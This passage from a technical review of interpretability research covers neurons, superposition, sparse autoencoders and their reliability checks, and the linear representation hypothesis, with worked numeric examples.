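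Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy for a neuron that responds to a specific topic such as Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

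We don't yet know how far these results extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that they depend on the texts used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A description that works only on ordinary text would be of limited use for predicting new behaviour.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each had a clear label, an explanation of one prediction would be very long. The study didn't test the 90% figure itself.

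A neuron's output may be more coherent than the set of inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

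### Directions that are not neurons

A transformer would still need superposition elsewhere even if its individual neurons had clear meanings. Each feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, or 192 neurons per dimension. If more than 1,600 neurons add distinct concepts, their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The more neurons have clear meanings, the more superposition the residual stream probably contains, unless a great many of them add the same few concepts.

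*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for this division, at least in models that use most of their capacity. (MLP is another name for the feedforward network.) Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saves. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components than neurons in the feedforward layers.

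Later layers can't recover everything the neurons add to the residual stream, either. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the stream has 5,376 dimensions, and by the last layer most of the 286,000 neurons needed for a token have contributed to it. If the strengths of these contributions varied independently, 5,376 numbers could not preserve them all. Later layers must therefore work with sums, in which many neurons push the activation in the same direction. A concept such as truth or sentiment could be one of these shared directions, without a dedicated neuron.

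Shone and Dunlap's practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* are consistent with this. They chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine evidence from many neurons. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi had found a similar advantage for combinations of neurons in image classifiers. Steering with the vectors that single neurons add worked about as well as trained methods in Shone and Dunlap's tests.

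The case for looking beyond neurons is therefore strongest in the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. If the stream holds more features than dimensions, PCA can't find them all, because it finds at most one direction per dimension. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit and learn many more directions.

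## Finding directions without labels, from 2023

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already named and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns many directions from a network's activations alone. People then try to work out what each direction represents. Papers usually call these directions features, but researchers disagree about whether they match anything the network uses. The word *latent* avoids assuming that they do.

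### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the study from Anthropic that popularised the method, write each activation *x* as a constant vector plus a sum of directions *d*, each multiplied by a strength *f*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

For any one activation, nearly all the strengths should be zero. The *encoder* calculates each latent's strength by taking the dot product of the activation and a set of weights, adding a constant and applying ReLU. These strengths are the sparse code. The *decoder* multiplies each latent's direction, which has length 1, by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and the decoder's output. The sparsity penalty is the total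 of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

Suppose that a French legal text produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), that the constant vector is zero, and that the list has three latents:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Constant | Result before ReLU | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| law | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| French | (−2, 1) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1) |
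| French law | (1, 1) | −1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The decoder outputs 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44). This differs from the activation by 0.12 and 0.16, so the reconstruction loss is 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 and the total loss is 0.22.

The activation is also exactly 1.2 times the "law" direction plus 1.6 times the "French" direction. That sum has no reconstruction loss, but its penalty is 0.28, so training leads to the single latent instead. Three directions in a plane can produce the same point in infinitely many ways, and the penalty selects one of them. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

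### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 feedforward neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and focused on one with 4,096. One of the researchers rated how interpretable the latents and neurons were, without knowing which were which. Scores above 8 meant fairly easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

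One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held the latent at its maximum, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing a list of numbers.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a separate autoencoder on it. The Arabic latent had a close counterpart in the second autoencoder, and the two latents' activity on the same text had a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features exist beyond one model.

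In 2024, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a widely used commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million latents. The best-known latent, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team fixed the feature's strength at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

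Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* how this kind of amplification works. They encode the activation, replace one latent's strength with a fixed value and decode the result. Then they add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This changes the activation only along that latent's direction. In the example, raising "French law" from 1.8 to 10 adds 8.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation.

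The Golden Gate Bridge result shows that a direction found without labels can have a strong and specific effect on a model's output. It is weaker evidence that Claude uses this exact direction as a unit, because neighbouring directions might have had a similar effect, and the experiment used activations stronger than the model normally reaches.

### Splitting and absorption

In a longer list, several specific latents often replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. Their list of 512 had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The list of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. A list of 16,384 had many more. Another long list had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the network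 has many similar features in tight clusters, and that a short list summarises each cluster.

*Feature absorption* leaves gaps in a general latent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a latent for words that begin with "e", which stays off for "elephant" because a more specific latent activates instead. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for an initial "e" and (0, 1) for "elephant". Two latents reconstruct the sum, (1, 1), with a total strength of 2. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is 29% lower. A detector based on the general latent would miss "elephant", although a linear probe could find the initial "e" in every word.

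The sparsity penalty can therefore work against reusable directions. In the earlier example, a network can represent 1,024 drawings with ten attribute directions. A drawing with five of the attributes, each at strength 1, needs five latents with a total strength of 5. A latent reserved for that exact drawing needs a strength of only √5, or about 2.24. An autoencoder with 1,024 latents could reduce its penalty by giving each combination its own latent, even though the network uses ten shared directions.

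Finding many specific latents is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks reusable directions. The angles between the latents are more informative. If two drawings have five attributes each and share four, their latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8, whereas the similarity would be 0 if the network gave each drawing its own axis.

### Reconstruction and compression

A longer list can include everything on a shorter one, so the best achievable fit never gets worse as the list grows. Bricken and colleagues measured the fit by replacing the feedforward layer's activations with their reconstructions. With 4,096 latents, the reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and with 131,072 they preserved 94.5%. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a list could have one latent for every activation in the data. It would fit perfectly with one active latent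 at a time, but it would not show what the activations have in common.

The number of features is partly the researcher's choice. A low reconstruction error shows that sums of a few listed directions come close to the activations, but not that the network uses those directions or that the list is a compact description. Identifying one active latent takes 12 bits with a list of 4,096 and 17 bits with a list of 131,072. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't include this difference. Sharkey and colleagues mention total description length as a possible alternative to sparsity.

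Even a very long list of latents can leave out much of the information a model uses. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a list of 16 million latents, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

An autoencoder can also fit the activations well with the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct list length and number of active latents. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance. One of these,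 BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly those that were most common.

This is a hard test, because 20 random directions in 100 dimensions interfere heavily. The noise in each reading is about 0.45 by the earlier estimate for superposition, compared with a signal of about 1. But TopK succeeded with equally common directions, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. The fit alone did not show that the other three had failed.

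### Different runs, different lists

If the directions belong to the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder weights and their directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

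Longer lists overlapped less. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia list had no match in any of eight other runs. Some of the unmatched latents still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run can miss directions that people would find meaningful. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty described above were more consistent than TopK, even at similar levels of sparsity, so the overlap depends on the method as well as the model.

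A larger experiment suggests that the disagreement is partly about how to divide up a shared space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

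Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents activate less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

Although the individual unstable latents changed between runs, the subspace they spanned was similar each time. Any two independent directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two runs can find the same plane but different directions within it. The same can happen with a concept that lies on a circle or other curve, because each straight direction can cover only part of it. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents' subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, so the subspaces from two runs would overlap considerably by chance.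 A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well in another, which is better evidence that the subspaces were similar.

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined latents from several runs and built new lists from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these lists fitted the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, so researchers can avoid much of the instability this way.

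### Networks with random weights

Like probes, latents need an untrained network as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated the latent most, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated it.

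In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models. They were close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores were similar because a network with random weights still handles the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can find latents for single words such as "papers" or "trainers", which are easy to describe. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words.

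The average score doesn't show this difference. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on their one-layer model and found many single-word latents, but could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues argue that good average scores can't prove that autoencoders learn anything from trained networks, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

Korznikov and colleagues applied a related check to the autoencoder itself. They trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but restricted what they could learn. Some versions kept either their directions or their encoder weights fixed at random values. Others could adjust their directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines scored 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders.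 They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for classifying text from a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for targeted edits.

The 0.8 limit still leaves substantial room for learning. A direction can consist of 0.8 times its starting vector plus 0.6 times any vector at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline is therefore far from random, but the results still show that the standard scores barely distinguish freely learned directions from heavily restricted ones.

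### Comparisons with simpler methods

The latents could still be useful even if they are partly products of the method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model generated 144 labelled training examples per concept. One simple method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it.

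For detection, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For steering, a language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
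| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| word counts, without activations | 0.914 | not applicable |
| fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Much of the autoencoder's poor detection came from choosing latents by their descriptions. Choosing them with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which only matched a classifier that counted words and used nothing from inside the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse than the autoencoder at steering.

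Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which latents would make better probes. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. Their autoencoder probes were linear classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. For each task, they picked the best method on one set of data and scored it on another, both with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

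With plenty of good data, an autoencoder probe was the best option for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average final score. They didn't improve results on average when there were few training examples or one answer was rare, and they did worse than ordinary linear probes when some labels were wrong. They also often did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

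### Choosing latents by their effects

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that detect something in the input from latents that change the output. One latent in Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another, which promoted "hair", produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

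To find useful latents, they amplified each one on a neutral prompt and checked whether the words associated with its direction became more likely. Keeping only the latents that passed this test gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580.

The selection accounts for only part of the gain, because Arad and colleagues' own scores without it were already 0.293 and 0.387. The selection also removes concepts whose latents are hard to steer with, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

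Jørgensen and Hansen improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as baseball, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They also chose the amplification separately for each latent. In Gemma 2 9B, steering then performed almost as well as LoRA for several forums but still worse than prompting. They tested only the 50 best pairs of tag and latent from each forum, so good latents for steering exist for some concepts but may not exist for every concept a user might want.

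Newer work tries to make the choice more systematic. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which suggests combining the latents that a concept has been split into. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arrangement of neighbouring directions partly predicts how much amplification a latent needs. The prediction weakens in deep layers, and in Qwen3-8B it indicates only whether a latent can steer at all.

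For a concept that people can already label, these results give little reason to prefer an autoencoder to a simple probe or a prompt. Autoencoders are most clearly useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, as with the latent for base64 that encodes readable text. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from descriptions of an autoencoder's latents. But the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had one.

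## Stating the linear representation hypothesis precisely, from 2023

A direction that works well for reading a concept can work poorly when added to a model's activations to steer its output, as Wu and colleagues found with linear probes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how the directions for reading and steering are related at a language model's last layer, where the mathematics is simplest.

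### Three claims about one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as anything that can change in a text while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other. Language and sex are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

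"Concepts are linear" can mean three things. The subspace claim is that the step between two words that differ only in the concept lies along the same direction for every such pair. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing separable concepts.

At the last layer, the subspace claim implies the measurement claim, because each token's logit is the dot product of the activation with that token's output vector. Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for "man", (1, 1) for "woman", (2, 0) for "king" and (3, 1) for "queen". In both pairs, the female word's vector minus the male word's is (1, 1), so the difference between their logits is the activation's dot product with (1, 1). If the activation is (1, 1), the difference is 2, which makes "queen" *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king".

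So the step between words is already a probe, without any training on labelled text. Park and colleagues see this as an advantage. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might respond partly to sex, but the step from English words to their French translations would not.

The same step is a bad choice for steering. Adding (1, 1) to the activation raises "queen" by 2 relative to "king", but it also raises "king" by 2 relative to "man", so the output becomes more royal as well as more female. Adding (0, 1) raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king" and leaves "king" unchanged relative to "man". In general, the added vector must have a positive dot product with the concept's own step and a dot product of zero with the step of every separable concept.

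### Why angles depend on a choice

The steps for sex and royalty in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the concepts are separable. That number is less informative than it seems, because cosine similarity depends on how the axes are scaled. For example, a shift of (1, 1) and a readout with weights (1, 1) have a dot product of 2 and a cosine similarity of 1. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of 10, the shift becomes (10, 1), and the readout needs weights of (0.1, 1) to give the same readings as before. The dot product is still 2, but the cosine similarity falls to about 0.2.

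Stretching the output vectors along one axis and shrinking the last activations along it by the same factor leaves every logit unchanged. Training depends only on the probabilities computed from the logits, so it cannot determine which angles are right. Measuring angles therefore requires choosing an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and others weight or mix the axes first.

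Park and colleagues define the *causal inner product*, a rule under which separable concepts are at right angles. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this rule also converts the step between words into the vector to add for steering.

Finding the rule directly would take the directions of thousands of concepts. They instead assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The rule can then come from the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together:

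⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov⁻¹ *b*.

For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the step for sex, (1, 1), by the inverse gives (0, 4), which points the same way as the steering vector (0, 1). Multiplying the step for royalty, (2, 0), by the inverse gives (2, −2). The dot product of this result with the step for sex is 0, so the two concepts are now at right angles.

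Using this rule is equivalent to *whitening* the space, which means rescaling it so that the vocabulary spreads out equally in all directions. Up to a rotation, whitening moves the four words to (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), turning a slanted parallelogram into a square. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension in the rule, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity.

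### The test on LLaMA-2

They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts: 22 relations from the BATS analogy test, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and rare synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". For each word pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and projected the left-out pair's difference onto that average. These projections were much larger than those for random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most concepts' directions were also nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product, apart from those of related concepts such as verb forms.

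Park and colleagues computed a direction from pairs of French words and their Spanish translations, then projected the model's activations for excerpts from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto it. The projections separated the two languages, while projections onto the direction for sex did not. They hadn't used the excerpts to compute the direction, so this is good evidence that directions computed from word pairs can be used to detect properties of a whole context.

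They also steered the model after the words "Long live the". Without steering, its most likely next word was "king". Adding the vector for sex at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely, and at 0.4 the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". This test is less demanding than it looks because the vector is added just before the model computes its logits. The addition therefore changes the difference between any two logits by the same amount in every context, and that amount can be calculated from the output vectors alone.

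The method also needs pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many pairs helps with this ambiguity, but not with concepts that have no pairs.

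### Categories as shapes

Some concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to these concepts by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

Park and colleagues reason that steering a model towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "cat", which is possible only if both words have the same dot product with the animal vector. In a perfect representation, all animal words would have the same dot product with this vector, and all other words would have a dot product of zero. "Robin" and "penguin" would likewise have the same dot product with the bird vector, so typicality, which Saxe and colleagues placed along the category's axis, would have to be represented elsewhere. Park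 and colleagues expect real models to follow the rule only approximately.

Steering towards "animal" should not favour birds over mammals, so the animal vector must be at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "bird". By the same reasoning, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a component at right angles to it. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one alternative at each corner.

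Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scaled the scores so that members should get 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

Adding the vector for the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds for a particular pair of words by more than three. The plant–animal contrast is therefore separated from the mammal–reptile contrast much better for whole categories than for individual words.

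If the theory is right, the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, which could make them hard to separate with a sparse autoencoder. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for the "animal" vector and for the differences between it and the "mammal" and "bird" vectors.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a category by its attributes, instead of by its members as a polytope does. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and "bird" is the region where all of a bird's attributes exceed their thresholds. Adding the attribute "can hunt" narrows this to a smaller region for birds of prey, so a subcategory's region lies inside its category's region.

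### The same right angles in random data

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening would produce these right angles for almost any categories, including meaningless ones. Suppose six tokens, a to f, each lie on their own axis after whitening. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, exactly as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members instead of the average. The product is then −2, but the argument works with the average.)

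Gemma 2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot put them all at right angles. But random directions in such a large space are already nearly perpendicular, so a plot barely shows the difference. Golechha and colleagues used the original code and found the same right angles for categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and for untrained output vectors. Random categories also formed polytopes, because in so many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape that a few others span. Even joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

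In one of several controls, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine similarities moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues reply that this had to happen, whatever the words mean. If a category and its supposed parent have vectors of equal length at right angles, the vector from the parent to the category has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the parent.

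The blegg example works because every mammal word is also an animal word. Park and colleagues used a better control for this overlap, estimating each category from its own random 70% of words so that a subcategory's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The right angles remained with the real output vectors, but with shuffled ones the cosine similarity was about −0.2. Shuffling leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so whitening can't explain the difference.

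The blegg example explains the difference. If we estimate "blegg" from only a and b, its vector is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the step to a subcategory containing only c has a dot product of −1/2 with it. The right angle disappears because c has nothing in common with a and b. Real animal words do share something, so two different samples give similar vectors. The control is therefore evidence that members of a category share a component, as the scores of the held-out words also suggest, but it is weaker evidence that the model encodes hierarchy as right angles.

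Whitening may also remove meaningful overlaps. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared embeddings with surveys in which people rated words on various scales. Without whitening, the cosine similarities between the directions for different scales tracked the correlations between people's ratings (r = 0.76). Whitened embeddings matched the ratings less well. Nava and Wyart, who derived hierarchical structure from word counts, likewise conclude that the structure is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

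### One hypothesis or a family

The dispute is partly about which inner product to use. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often make this choice without stating it. When the space was stretched, the shift and the readout changed in opposite ways, so they are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in what represents the concept and in which changes to the space only change how it is described.

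None of the basic claims requires an inner product. For example, whether two steps are parallel does not depend on how angles are measured. But the usual evidence for these claims does require an inner product, as the table shows. The table applies when readouts change along with the space, as in the stretching example.

| Quantity | After a rotation | After scaling all axes equally | After stretching one axis |
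|---|---|---|---|
| a readout's dot product with a shift | same | same | same |
| number of dimensions of a subspace | same | same | same |
| cosine similarity of two shifts | same | same | can change |
| subspace found by PCA | same | same | can change |
| length of a steering vector | same | can change | can change |

(In the table, "same" for a subspace means that it turns or stretches along with the space.)

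One study can move between rows without anyone noticing. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known study of how chatbots refuse requests. In one experiment, the researchers added a refusal vector to the activations, so the vector's length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along that vector, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, but they support different claims.

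In a transformer, the attention weight between two tokens depends on the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match can change the cosine similarities among keys, but it doesn't change the model's output. Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in that set are facts about the model people use. They agree, but reply that researchers should then check other training runs before generalising.

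Even in fixed coordinates, the readout vector for "cat" earlier differed from the vector that "cat" added, and the two can differ much more. For example, if a concept adds (0.1, 1), the readout weights (10, 0) give a reading of 1, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors can be almost perpendicular, but not if both must have lengths close to 1. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity, as many studies do, therefore also relies on an assumption about their lengths.

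### Strong, weak and testable versions

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that *some* are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, including days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. The weak version is true if there is even one good example, however many counterexamples there are, so it gives little reason to expect the next concept to be linear.

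Lee and colleagues found that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify using probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, often relying on results about other concepts or layers. Studies can also use the same name for different concepts. For example, "gender" means the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question" in another.

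One proposal is that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and specify how to score errors and how much error to tolerate. A concept is then linearly represented if some weights *W* and constant *b* keep the average error of *Wh* + *b* within that tolerance, where *h* is the activation. The result can depend on the data chosen. In Othello, for example, the colour of a disc fails this test over a whole game but passes on odd-numbered moves alone, while "mine or yours" passes in both cases.

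This is a claim about *formation*, meaning that the network has produced an activation from which the concept can be read. A claim about *use* is that later computation depends on it. Showing this requires editing the activation and checking that the output changes accordingly. Neither definition requires the direction to be reusable. For example, a network that gives each drawing its own axis would pass the formation test for size.

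### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

Park and colleagues' proofs rely on the last activation feeding directly into the logits. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which traces linear structure to softmax and the training objective, relies on the same fact. An activation in the middle of the network first passes through further attention and feedforward layers, which are not linear, and neither of Park and colleagues' papers settles whether their results hold there.

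But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 for concepts including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. They also cite work on political perspective in which the middle layers did best.

Lee and colleagues show that the three claims can be connected at any layer by using the same vector *v* for adding and for reading. Adding α*v* to an activation then raises its dot product with *v* by α times the squared length of *v*. But this assumes that the readout and the shift are the same vector, which stops being true when an axis is stretched. It also predicts only the reading at that layer, not what the model will write. They consider it an open problem why linear structure should be clearest where the theory doesn't apply.

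## Testing whether a model uses a direction, from 2023

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding a multiple of it to an activation, removing the activation's component along it, or replacing that component with its value on another input.

### Adding, removing and swapping

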